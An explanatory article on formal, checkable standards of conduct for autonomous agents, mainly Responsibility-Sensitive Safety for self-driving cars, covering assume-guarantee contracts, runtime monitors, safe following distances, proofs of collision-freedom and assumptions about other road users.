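# Formal, Checkable Standards of Acceptable Conduct for AI Agents

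## What a checkable standard of conduct is

A checkable standard of conduct is a rule precise enough that a procedure can decide, from a record or a prediction of events, whether an agent kept it. Researchers in automated driving have developed the idea furthest, partly because a driverless car shares the road with people it does not control, and partly because courts and regulators need to know what counts as careful driving by a machine. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Software agents that browse, buy and write code raise the same problem, but with far fewer settled answers.

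### The boxed-in car

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper that introduced RSS, calls an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, has no such action, because it cannot prevent a collision if another driver swerves or brakes badly enough. Such positions occur on every highway with more than two lanes, so the car's designers could avoid them only by leaving it parked.

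Something close to this happened in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo robotaxi had stopped in a queue, in the middle of three lanes, with another car stopped behind it. According to the crash report filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, an SUV then hit the car behind at extreme speed, and that car hit the Waymo. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that six vehicles were struck and a passenger in one of the others was killed. Nobody blamed the Waymo for the crash, which was the first fatal collision in the US to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

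A rule of conduct has to limit what the agent itself does, which means separating the agent's part in events from everyone else's. A car that was hit while standing still in traffic would violate "never be in an accident", as it would any other rule against accidents based only on outcomes.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Two cars in a single lane can illustrate the basic terms. A *state* describes the world at one instant. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to RSS from the standpoint of logic, it consists of the positions and velocities of the two cars. A *trajectory*, or trace, is a sequence of states, such as the front car slowing to a halt while the gap behind it shrinks from forty metres to ten. A *world model* defines which states may follow which after each action. For example, if the rear car brakes for a tenth of a second, the front car may meanwhile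 have done anything its engine and brakes allow. Such models deliberately leave the other party's choice open. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, calls them grey-box models, in which several possible next steps represent what the environment might do.

An *assumption* removes some of those possibilities. For the rear car, the assumption might be that the front car never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, a value Hasuo gives as an example. A *guarantee* is what the agent must ensure in every remaining case, here that the rear car does not hit the front one. An *assume-guarantee contract*, written (A, G), pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G. By the standard definition, which *Pacti* (2023) sets out, a component implements the contract if G holds in every environment that meets A.

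Under the definition in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021), a state satisfies a contract if the assumption excludes that state or the guarantee holds in it. The agent therefore breaks the contract only when the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared and the rear car runs into it, the rear car has kept its contract regardless of the damage, because the assumption excludes braking that hard.

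A contract is *realisable* if the agent has a strategy that ensures G for every behaviour of its surroundings that A allows. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) treats a bare requirement as a contract whose assumption is always true. "Never be in an accident" is a bare requirement, and it is unrealisable because other drivers can always act in a way that causes one, as with the boxed-in car. *Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts using Skolemized Proofs of Realizability* (2016) gives a simpler example, in which a component receives two numbers, x and y, and must output "true" when x ≤ y and "false" when x ≥ y. If x and y are assumed to differ, the component is easy to build. Without that assumption, the contract is unrealisable, because the component would have to output both "true" and "false" when x = y.

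A weakness of contracts of this form is that the agent keeps the contract automatically once the assumption fails. Read literally, the rear driver has no obligation to a front driver who brakes too hard, and might even gain by provoking the hard braking. RSS partly addresses this with a separate principle that a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so. Hasuo treats this and the other RSS principles as contracts among all road users, in which each must obey the principles and may assume that the others do. The argument has two parts because this reasoning appears circular. The first part shows that a car avoids collisions if the others behave responsibly. The second shows that the car itself behaves responsibly, so the others can rely on it.

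### Safety and liveness

Some guarantees are much easier to check than others. Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety properties*, under which something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, under which something good eventually does. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates Alpern and Schneider's sharper definitions. A finite stretch of the record can refute a safety property but not a liveness property, because any finite stretch can still continue in a way that fulfils the liveness property.

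"Never hit the car in front" is a safety property. If the rear car breaks it, the record contains the moment of contact, and nothing later undoes it. "Eventually let the waiting car merge" is a liveness property. A driver who has refused for an hour may still give way in the next minute, so no finite record proves a breach. Alpern and Schneider also showed that every property of a trajectory is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property.

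A monitor is a program that reads events as they occur and reports whether a rule has been satisfied or broken. Bollig's monitors return "true", "false" or, when the record is inconclusive, a question mark. Given the rule "no error ever occurs", the monitor switches from the question mark to "false" at the first error. It returns "true" only if the world model rules out any error from then on. So a monitor for a safety property can detect a breach promptly but can rarely confirm that none will ever occur. By contrast, a finite record can confirm "eventually s" but can rarely refute it, as *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out. No finite record can confirm or refute "s happens infinitely often". Most liveness properties pose a similar problem, according to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), because there may be no finite record that gives a conclusive answer.

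Adding a deadline avoids the problem. "Let the waiting car merge within thirty seconds" is a safety property, because any breach is on record once the thirty seconds are up. However, somebody has to justify the chosen time limit.

Even a safety property is checkable only by an observer who can see the relevant facts. Bollig gives the example of a system whose faulty and fault-free runs look identical from outside, so no monitor can detect the fault. Similarly, a rule about following distance is of little use if nobody logs the distance. Some requirements can't be checked from a single record because they compare one run with another, such as the requirement that a secret input make no difference to a public output. A system can also satisfy a safety property by doing nothing, as a car that stays parked satisfies "never hit the car in front".

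### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers have long argued over how much the law should settle in advance. In law, a *rule* states what counts as compliance. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the examples of a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit and the minimum age of thirty-five for a US president. A *standard* calls for judgement. For example, a grocery shop must clean up a spill with reasonable care under the circumstances, but the law sets no time limit.

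The obligation behind that example is the *duty of care*. Under this part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that traffic law is well defined except for this duty, which depends on social norms and becomes clearer only as courts decide cases about past accidents.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the economic costs and benefits of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers must work out their content before anyone acts. Standards cost more to use, because each person has to interpret them when deciding what to do, and an adjudicator has to interpret them again afterwards. When people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it, but the rule may forbid harmless conduct and allow harmful conduct. Rules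 can be simple or complex, since Kaplow defines them by whether their content is set before people act.

This accounting seems to favour rules for driverless cars. A fleet faces the same kinds of decision over and over, so a rule drafted once reduces the work of interpretation at every junction. But a badly drafted rule also repeats its mistake at every junction. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find the same problem in the European Union's AI Act. A regulator can verify, without making any qualitative judgement, that a firm tested its system and completed the documents. Whether the system is any safer as a result depends on how well the lawmakers predicted which processes would prevent harm. A requirement that works for credit scoring may be wrong for content moderation, and the Act's most demanding duties do not cover systems that generate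 deepfakes.

Perhaps, though, the machine could apply the open standard itself. *Law-Following AI* argues that legal scholars who imagine translating a few legal constraints into code underrate how well AI systems now reason about open-textured law. Patel and colleagues provide some evidence. They put twenty-five questions about reasonable quantities to twenty-six language models and compared the answers with a survey of 500 people, about half of whom judged what was reasonable and the rest what was ideal. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied much less. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, most models answered 24, in effect turning a standard into a fixed rule. On some questions the models were far from the human answer. The median person thought ten days a reasonable time to detain an immigrant before removal, while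 the median model answer was ninety.

The researchers asked bare questions and told the models to answer without reasoning, so the study measures first impressions more than legal skill. Still, better answers would not make the standard checkable. If one model judges that another took reasonable care, there is no agreed procedure for deciding whether that judgment is right.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that complex AI agents cannot be specified precisely. It gives the example of autonomous vehicles, which raise too many open questions for a perfect specification. This is hard to dispute if the specification must cover everything a good driver does. RSS, however, only sets a boundary that the car must not cross and leaves open how the car drives within it.

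### Three tests for a formal rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as one interpretation of the duty of care, and they set three tests that such an interpretation should pass.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), lists three requirements for a formal definition of a driver's duty of care. The definition should be *sound*, meaning that it agrees with how people understand the duty. Ideally, there would also be a proof that no accidents would happen if everybody followed it. It should be *useful*, meaning that it permits agile driving. A rule that a careful driver never affects anyone else fails this requirement, because a car could change lanes only into a gap large enough for all the others to carry on undisturbed. Nobody would call such a driver careless, but in most societies the car would end up blocking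 traffic. Finally, the definition should be *efficiently verifiable*, meaning that one can prove rigorously that the car implements it. This is difficult because an innocent-looking move may lead, much later, to an accident that is the car's fault, so a checker would have to search far ahead. RSS avoids the search with an inductive proof that safety at one moment carries over to the next. Hasuo describes this as reducing future safety to a condition on present quantities, which for two cars in a lane is a minimum following distance.

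The first two tests conflict, and the assumptions determine the trade-off between them. A car that prepares for more kinds of behaviour by others will meet fewer surprises but drive more timidly. At the extreme, a car that allows for the vehicle ahead stopping instantly must treat all moving traffic as stationary.

Only the third test is mathematical. Hasuo proves that the following-distance rule prevents collisions under its assumptions, but argues only informally that it respects the RSS principles, because nobody has defined those principles formally. People have to judge whether a set of inequalities amounts to reasonable care.

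### Proof by mileage

A developer might hope to skip all this by driving a very long way without an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer with a short lemma. Suppose that a car has an accident with probability p, below 0.1, in each hour of driving, and that testers run 1/p independent hours. The chance that they see no accident at all is

$$(1-p)^{1/p} \;\ge\; e^{-2} \approx 0.135,$$

because 1 − p ≥ e^(−2p) for p in this range. The bound is a loose one, and the true chance is above a third. A clean test of that length therefore cannot reliably distinguish the car from one that never has accidents.

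The paper puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. If society wants machines a thousand times safer than people, the figure becomes 30 billion miles. These are minimums, because getting the chance of a misleadingly clean record below 5 per cent takes about three times as many miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, similarly concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety where deaths and injuries are concerned.

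Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that changing a single line of the planning software restarts the count of accident-free miles, because the change may have introduced a new failure. They do not think simulation solves this. A simulator that predicts accidents correctly for one version of the software may fail for the next if the new version occasionally behaves oddly and confuses human drivers in a way nobody modelled. They also object that when a car kills someone, people need to know why it acted as it did, which no number of accident-free miles can explain.

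The restart argument is probably too strict, because it leaves out what engineers already know about a system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses a statistical method that includes prior evidence. In one example, this method requires 69 million fatality-free miles, compared with 275 million under RAND's approach. The mileage required for the paper's more demanding claims is still prohibitive.

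All of this applies to proof by mileage, especially to proving before release that a very rare event is rare enough. Crash records are still useful. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about nine times the lower figure and under 1 per cent of the higher, and reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark. Human drivers have such crashes often enough for a fleet of this size to show a difference. But the tally includes crashes regardless of fault, so it cannot establish whether the car behaved properly in any one of them.

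## Deriving a rule: the safe distance between cars

Anyone who wants to judge how a car behaved in one encounter needs a rule for that kind of encounter. The designers of RSS derive such rules. They start from a common-sense principle, add numerical assumptions about what other road users may do, and work out how the car must drive so that no collision can follow. Hasuo lists five principles behind the model, which in plain words are:

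1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when the other driver is not giving it.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. If you can prevent a crash without causing another, do so.

### The following distance

Suppose a rear car travels at speed v_r behind a front car travelling at v_f. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the gap between them safe if the rear car would avoid a collision even in the worst case. In that case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate b_max, while the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at only its minimum rate b_min.

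In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max straight away. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, so the front car travels v_f²/2b_max. The rear car reacts late. During the response time it covers v_rρ at its original speed, plus ½aρ² because it may have been accelerating, and by the end it is moving at v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_min, which takes a further (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min. The gap has to make up the difference between the two totals:

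$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose two cars are both travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Let the response time be 0.5 seconds, the maximum acceleration 3 m/s², the minimum braking 4 m/s² and the maximum braking 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Distance in metres |
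|---|---|
| Rear car at its original speed during the response time | 12.5 |
| Extra distance if it accelerates during that time | 0.375 |
| Rear car braking from 26.5 m/s | 87.78 |
| Front car braking from 25 m/s (subtracted) | 39.06 |
| Safe distance | 61.6 |

The values are illustrative. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave regulators to set the real ones, and expect them to differ between wet and dry roads and between human drivers and machines.

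Most of the 61.6 metres comes from the difference in braking. If the rear car could also guarantee braking at 8 m/s², the safe distance would fall to 17.7 metres. Doubling the response time to a full second would add about 24 metres. The safe distance also grows faster than speed. With the original values, it is 1.6 seconds of travel at 10 m/s, 2.5 seconds at 25 m/s and 3.1 seconds at 35 m/s, so the usual advice to stay two seconds behind would give a longer gap than necessary in town and too short a gap on a motorway.

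The formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough as long as b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, because it is braking less hard. The gap therefore shrinks until both cars have stopped. So the cars are closest either at the start or when both have stopped, and a gap that is positive at both moments is positive throughout.

Placing the whole burden on the rear car makes sense only when both cars move in the same direction. If a driver reverses towards a parking space and hits the car behind, few people would blame the driver behind for following too closely. For cars that approach each other, RSS requires both to brake, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, including the response times. With the values above, that distance is about 201 metres when both cars travel at 25 m/s. The car on the wrong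 side of the road has to brake harder than the one on the correct side.

### Who has to respond

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways, so the model also needs a safe sideways distance. The worst case is that both cars accelerate sideways towards each other for the response time, then brake until neither is moving sideways. The distance is safe if at least a small margin μ then remains between them. No car holds a perfectly steady line, so fluctuations smaller than μ count as no sideways movement.

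Suppose that cars accelerate sideways by at most 0.2 m/s² and brake sideways by at least 0.8 m/s², again with a response time of half a second. Two cars driving straight need about 6 centimetres between them, plus the margin. If one is moving sideways towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.3 metres plus the margin.

A *dangerous situation* is a moment when both distances are unsafe. Two cars side by side on a motorway have no lengthwise gap at all, yet they are not in danger while the sideways distance is safe. Likewise, a car directly behind another is not in danger while it keeps the following distance. The *danger threshold* is the last safe moment before the danger began. (Earlier versions of the paper call it the "blame time".)

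Each car's *proper response*, meaning whether it must act and what it must do next, depends on which of the two distances was still safe just before the threshold.

If the cars are travelling in the same direction and the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time. After that, it must brake at *b_min* or harder until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. The front car must brake no harder than *b_max*.

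If the sideways distance became unsafe last, both cars may move freely within the sideways acceleration limit until the response time ends. Each must then brake sideways until it stops moving sideways. After that, it may move away from the other car but not towards it. If both distances become unsafe at the same time, the cars must obey both sets of limits.

This order of events gives a precise meaning to "cutting in recklessly". Suppose a car moves into a lane ten metres ahead of another car, with both travelling at 25 m/s. The lengthwise distance was already unsafe while the cars were in separate lanes, and only the sideways distance kept them out of danger. The sideways distance became unsafe last, so the merging car has to stop moving across. The car behind had no duty to leave room for it. If the same driver merges eighty metres ahead, the situation is not dangerous, because eighty metres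 exceeds the safe distance. If the car behind later closes to fifty metres, the lengthwise distance has become unsafe last, so the car behind must brake.

The cars' current positions are not enough to distinguish these cases. Two cars can end up ten metres apart in one lane because one cut in or because the other crept up. Checking the rule therefore requires a record that goes back to the danger threshold.

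### Junctions

Unlike cars in parallel lanes, cars at a junction travel in different directions. From a main road, a car approaching on a side road appears to move sideways at high speed, so the sideways distance becomes unsafe long before the car arrives. Without a further rule, drivers on the main road would have to slow down for every car about to wait at the stop sign.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle this by giving routes a priority and redefining the lengthwise distance for routes that cross. It is safe if any one of the following is true:

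- Each car on a route without priority could still stop before it entered the other route, even after accelerating through its response time.
- One car is ahead of the other relative to the junction, and the car behind could stop in time if the one ahead braked, as in a single lane.
- The two cars could not reach the shared piece of road at the same time, whatever they did within the permitted limits.

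The proper response again depends on what kept the two cars safe before. If they were safe because the side-road car could stop, that car must brake, while the main-road car may drive on normally.

Traffic lights need no separate rule, because a green light only gives a route priority. A driver who approaches on green must still stop for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance to do so. When another car's route is uncertain, the car checks every route the other might take.

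The same method applies to pedestrians, with smaller values. If someone standing in a residential street has a response time of half a second and can accelerate and brake at no more than 2 m/s², they could move 50 centimetres before stopping again, so an approaching car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. In a car park without marked routes, the model compares the sets of paths the cars could take, assuming that a car in an emergency keeps roughly to the arc it is already on.

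### Hidden road users

Because of blind spots, the model needs assumptions about what a driver cannot see. When a car leaves a car park beside a tall building, another car hidden by the building could be approaching fast enough to make the manoeuvre dangerous, however slowly the first car pulls out. A driver who had to rule out every such car could never leave.

Under RSS, a car must therefore assume that a hidden road user could be at any hidden place and moving at any speed, unless that would be an "unreasonable situation". One such situation is a road user moving at a speed outside the limits set for that location. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of a narrow street with a speed limit of 30 km/h, where the emerging driver might assume that nobody is going faster than 60 km/h. A car near a blind spot must also keep its own speed within the limits set for its location, since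 others may be unable to see it.

The other kind is a situation that two hidden road users could not have reached if both had always responded properly. This covers the case where a car is following another on a motorway and the car in front swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary vehicle. To be ready for that at 30 m/s, a car that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay about 45 metres behind, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider more than people keep in ordinary traffic. The follower may therefore assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever lies ahead, but it must still respond properly as soon as the stationary vehicle comes into view.

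The argument from ordinary traffic depends heavily on the braking figure. With the values used for the 61.6-metre example, the normal following distance at 30 m/s is 83 metres, and allowing for a hidden stationary vehicle would raise it to 139 metres. Drivers who think 45 metres is excessive would reject both distances.

Children behind parked cars are the hardest case. Suppose that a child could run out at 10 km/h from behind any parked car. By the authors' calculation, a driver who wanted to be certain of stopping before the child's path would have to crawl along at less than 1 m/s, even five metres away from the parked cars. An earlier version of the paper therefore accepts some collisions. The driver has to start braking within the response time of first being able to see the child, and from that moment until the impact must on average be moving more slowly than the child. To be sure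 of meeting this condition at a sideways distance x from the hiding place, the car may drive no faster than

$$v_{\max}(x) = b_{\min}\left(-\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + \frac{2x}{b_{\min}}}\right).$$

With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², this allows about 17 km/h at five metres and 9 km/h at two metres. A later, much simpler version lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step into its path. The mathematics works equally well with either assumption, but the later one makes driving past parked cars practical by excluding the case that most people would want the rule to cover.

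### Why nobody collides if everybody complies

The proof that compliance prevents collisions is an induction over time. It begins at a moment when no two road users are in a dangerous situation. At the next moment, each pair is either still safe, and so cannot be touching, or has just crossed the danger threshold. A pair that has crossed the threshold starts its proper response. The cars were at a safe distance at the threshold, which is defined as a distance from which these responses, even in their worst permitted form, end without contact, so they do not collide. They continue to respond until the situation is safe again or they have stopped. The argument then repeats, so there is no need to look further ahead.

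Hidden road users complicate this, because a car may not detect that it must respond. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle them with a second induction, over distance. Two road users ten centimetres apart can see each other. Suppose that all pairs closer than some distance d respond to each other as they would in full view, and consider a pair exactly d apart. If these two fail to respond, something must be hiding one from the other, and the proof assumes it is a third road user between them. The third is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so it responds properly to both. Proper behaviour can therefore produce their situation, so neither may dismiss it as unreasonable. Both must respond, which contradicts the assumption that they fail to. Because every road user has some minimum size, the distance shrinks by at least a fixed amount at each step, so the argument ends.

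The proof of this result, called "Utopia is possible", has a gap as written. It mentions only other road users as things that can hide a car, but buildings and hedges can hide one too. Cars that meet at a blind corner have to rely on the speed limits for hidden places, and the proof does not work through that case.

### Rules that cannot contradict each other

A car in traffic may be in a dangerous situation with several other cars at once. The induction works only if the car can respond properly to all of them at the same time.

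Under RSS, a car can always meet its duties to all its neighbours at once. Suppose a car is too close to the one ahead, and another is too close behind it. As the rear car of the first pair, it must brake by at least 4 m/s² once the response time is over. As the front car of the second pair, it must not brake by more than 8 m/s². Any braking between 4 and 8 m/s² satisfies both limits. Adding more cars ahead or behind repeats the same limits, so it never produces a conflict. RSS also defines sideways braking relative to the lane, so a car with neighbours on both sides can satisfy both duties by ceasing to drift. If it had to steer away from each neighbour instead, the two duties would conflict.

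A checker can therefore take each pair of cars separately, compute the limits, and keep only the actions that satisfy all of them. The work grows in proportion to the number of neighbours. Reasoning about all the cars jointly would be infeasible. If a planner divided each car's position, velocity and acceleration, lengthwise and sideways, into ten steps each, one car would have a million possible states and five cars would have 10³⁰.

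The property would be lost if the front car also had to speed up whenever another car came too close behind it. This extra duty would help that pair, but if the front car was itself too close to a stationary lorry, it would have to accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the lorry. It could not do both, so it would break the rule whatever it did. Each requirement could be reasonable on its own, so people who write conduct rules one case at a time need to check how the rules combine.

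### Preventing other people's accidents

The duties described so far assume that others do their part. Suppose a car cuts in ten metres ahead, so the sideways distance is the last to become unsafe. The basic response then requires the car behind to stop any sideways drift, though it was probably not drifting. It does not require the car to brake.

The fifth principle fills this gap. In an earlier version of the paper, the duty to evade is narrow. If another car cuts in without responding properly, the car behind must brake at a specified minimum rate, starting one response time after the other car has moved in front. The later version also covers swerving. In the motorway example, where the car ahead swerves and reveals a stationary vehicle, the follower must also swerve if that would avoid the crash.

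An evasive manoeuvre is legal under the model only if it would not cause another collision. Because the surrounding cars' movements are uncertain, the test uses a "naive prediction", which extrapolates each road user's present motion. If a car alongside rules out a swerve, the follower might brake as hard as it can and still hit the stationary vehicle without having broken the rule.

If everybody complies, this duty never arises, so it doesn't affect the proof that no collisions occur. But it is harder to check than the others because the check must cover every road user the manoeuvre might affect and forecast their likely motion, whereas the following distance allows for the worst they may do. A car can therefore make a legal evasive manoeuvre and still collide with someone who doesn't move as forecast.

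Hasuo describes a 2020 extension by de Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki that allows swerving at an earlier stage of the model, as part of the proper response. This shortens the required gap, because a car that can either brake or steer around an obstacle needs less room.

### What the original proofs left out

The following-distance formula itself is incomplete. It compares the two cars' final positions, but *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies cases in which the cars collide before they stop. This can happen when the rear car has better brakes. In the calculation, the rear car passes through the front car while both are slowing down and still stops behind it.

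Swapping the two braking values in the earlier example shows the problem. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the original formula gives a negative number, so the safe distance is set to zero. But the rear car gains 0.9 metres on the front car during the half second it takes to react. It is then moving 3.5 m/s faster than the front car, and gains another 1.5 metres before their speeds match. The cars therefore need a gap of about 2.4 metres to avoid touching.

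Koopman and colleagues add a term to the original formula for cases where the rear car is faster at the end of the response time and can also brake harder. They find the smallest gap by calculating the distance between the cars at the moment their speeds are equal. In all other cases, they keep the original formula.

The error is small in metres, and the original proof assumes, in passing, that b_min is smaller than b_max. But the lemma that states the formula omits this condition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that regulators could set b_min higher for a robotic car because it brakes more effectively than a person, which would move b_min closer to the range where the formula fails. In a later version of the proof, Hasuo states the condition explicitly and marks it as crucial. That proof covers the four ways the two speeds can change relative to each other and confirms that, in each,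 the cars are closest at the start or when the rear car stops.

Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel supported, also list physical conditions that can break the formula's assumptions. A car in a tight bend uses some of its grip to turn, which leaves less for braking. A car also slows less quickly on a downhill slope. Puddles, worn tyres and overheated brakes can all reduce braking below b_min, while the front car can decelerate faster than b_max if it hits a fallen boulder. In one of their examples, a car descends into an icy valley with a long gap to the car in front. The rear car slides on the ice to the bottom. The front car, which has already slid up the far side, slides back down and hits it.

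That example does not refute the no-collision theorem. Both drivers may have followed the rules, but the theorem covers only cases in which brakes work as assumed and the front car does not roll backwards. Widening the assumptions to cover cases like this one can make the required distance much longer. For two cars at 25 m/s with a half-second response time, the safe distances in Koopman and colleagues' table range from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake.

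Hasuo criticizes the proofs because they were worked out on paper and nobody had written them in a formal language that lets software check each step. A careful reader can check the proof for two cars in a lane without software, but Hasuo expects people to make mistakes in proofs about more complicated traffic. Roohi and colleagues had tried to give RSS rules machine-checked proofs and argued that none of the existing automatic tools suited the task.

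A rule for following another car in a lane doesn't help at a roundabout, so engineers have to derive and prove a rule for each kind of situation. Hasuo shows that a car never collides if, at every moment, either the condition of some proven rule holds or the car is carrying out the response of a rule whose condition held when the response began. The first half of this requirement is hard to meet because the number of situations to cover is huge, and the guarantee doesn't apply at any moment that no rule covers.

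### Rules that also get the car somewhere

A car can obey all of these rules without ever reaching its destination. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo et al., 2022) addresses this weakness with rules that guarantee the car achieves a stated goal and avoids collisions on the way.

Their main example is a car in the left lane of a motorway that needs to stop at a particular place on the right-hand shoulder, perhaps because it must return control to a human driver. To get there, it must cross another lane of traffic. The original rules keep it from hitting other cars, but as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out, this is necessary but not sufficient. The car may never get across if it brakes whenever a gap looks tight, and it may overshoot the stopping place if it accelerates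 to pass the traffic. It has to choose whether to merge ahead of or behind a neighbouring car while there is still time to do either.

To prove rules for such sequences, the researchers adapted Floyd–Hoare logic, a classic method for proving that computer programs do what they should. A statement in the older logic has three parts. If a precondition holds and the program runs, a postcondition holds at the end. The new logic, called dFHL, adds differential equations, which describe continuous motion, and a condition that must hold throughout. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) writes its statements as

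$$[P]\;\alpha\;[Q] : S.$$

This means that if P is true when the car begins the manoeuvre α, then the manoeuvre ends, Q is true when it ends, and S is true throughout. In the following-distance rule, P is that the gap exceeds d_min, α is braking after the response time, Q is that the rear car has stopped, and S is that the cars do not touch.

The value of the notation lies in joining manoeuvres together. If one manoeuvre leads from A to B and another leads from B to C, then doing both in turn leads from A to C. Hasuo (2023), in *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, a set of workshop slides, breaks the derivation of the pull-over rule into four steps:

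1. Split the task into stages with simpler goals, such as matching the speed of traffic, changing to the middle lane, changing to the shoulder and stopping at the chosen place.
2. Devise one or more proper responses for each stage, including alternatives for merging ahead of the neighbouring car or behind it.
3. Work backwards from the final goal to find what must be true at the start of each stage.
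4. Combine the results into one rule for the whole task.

Working backwards makes the car plan ahead. A car on the shoulder at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop, so the lane change before this stage must end with at least 50 metres left and safe distances from other cars. The lane change has its own starting conditions, which become part of the goal for the stage before that. The finished rule lists several starting conditions, each with a matching sequence of manoeuvres. As long as at least one condition is true, the car has a proven way to reach the shoulder.

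Hasuo's slides compare three controllers in simulation. The first was an ordinary driving program with no safety rule. The other two ran the same program under a supervisor, which took over with the proper response when the condition of an RSS rule was about to fail. One supervisor used the original RSS rule and the other used the goal-aware rule.

In one scenario, the unsupervised program cut in dangerously. The original rule prevented this, but the car never reached the shoulder. With the goal-aware rule, the car braked, merged behind the other car and reached the shoulder safely. In another scenario, all three controllers arrived safely, and the goal-aware one was quicker because it accelerated and merged in front. Hasuo takes the second result as an answer to the complaint that provably safe cars must be overly cautious. The two simulations show that a stronger guarantee can permit bolder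 driving because it covers the whole manoeuvre, though they cannot show how often this advantage would appear in real traffic. The stronger guarantee also requires the assumptions about other drivers to hold for the entire manoeuvre, not just for the few seconds of an emergency stop.

The same group has since extended the logic to layered rules, so that a car can fall back on a weaker guarantee when it cannot keep a stronger one. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the logic to junctions, using an algorithm that finds the safety condition once engineers specify how the car will respond. For the pull-over rule, software checks the individual steps of the proof, but people still have to choose the stages and devise the manoeuvres.

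## Choosing what may be assumed about others

A proof that nobody collides covers only the behaviour that its assumptions allow. Designers can allow for a wider range of behaviour by requiring a longer gap, but the mathematics does not determine how wide that range should be.

### Four kinds of assumption

The most cautious designer assumes that others may do anything physically possible. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a game between two cars, in which one tries to avoid a collision and the other tries to cause one, using any steering, braking or acceleration it is capable of. A position is safe only if the first car can always escape, so its safety doesn't depend on the other driver's skill or goodwill. Busy roads have hardly any such positions, as in the example of the boxed-in car. A stricter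 test works out everywhere each car could go and fails any position from which the two could collide. Two cars passing on a narrow country road always fail this test, because both drivers could steer into the middle.

Physical limits are also hard to establish. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, gives the braking of modern cars as up to 12 m/s². But Koopman and colleagues point out that a rigorous proof cannot assume a maximum grip unless somebody restricts which tyres people may fit.

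A designer could have the car assume that other drivers obey the law. The car would be safe when they did, and could cross on green without allowing for anyone running the red light. It would fail whenever somebody broke the law, which is common. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) studied recordings Waymo published from six US cities. Excluding slow traffic, they found that drivers strictly complied with the speed limit in just over 60 per cent of cases.

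The law is little help with following distance. German law requires a gap long enough to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but gives no figure for "suddenly". Braking at 10 m/s² to avoid hitting a child is presumably legal, so legal behaviour includes some of the hardest braking possible.

Assuming that others will carry on as they are is not nearly cautious enough. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of an emergency braking system that acts two seconds before a predicted impact. If a car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s, the system does nothing until they are two centimetres apart.

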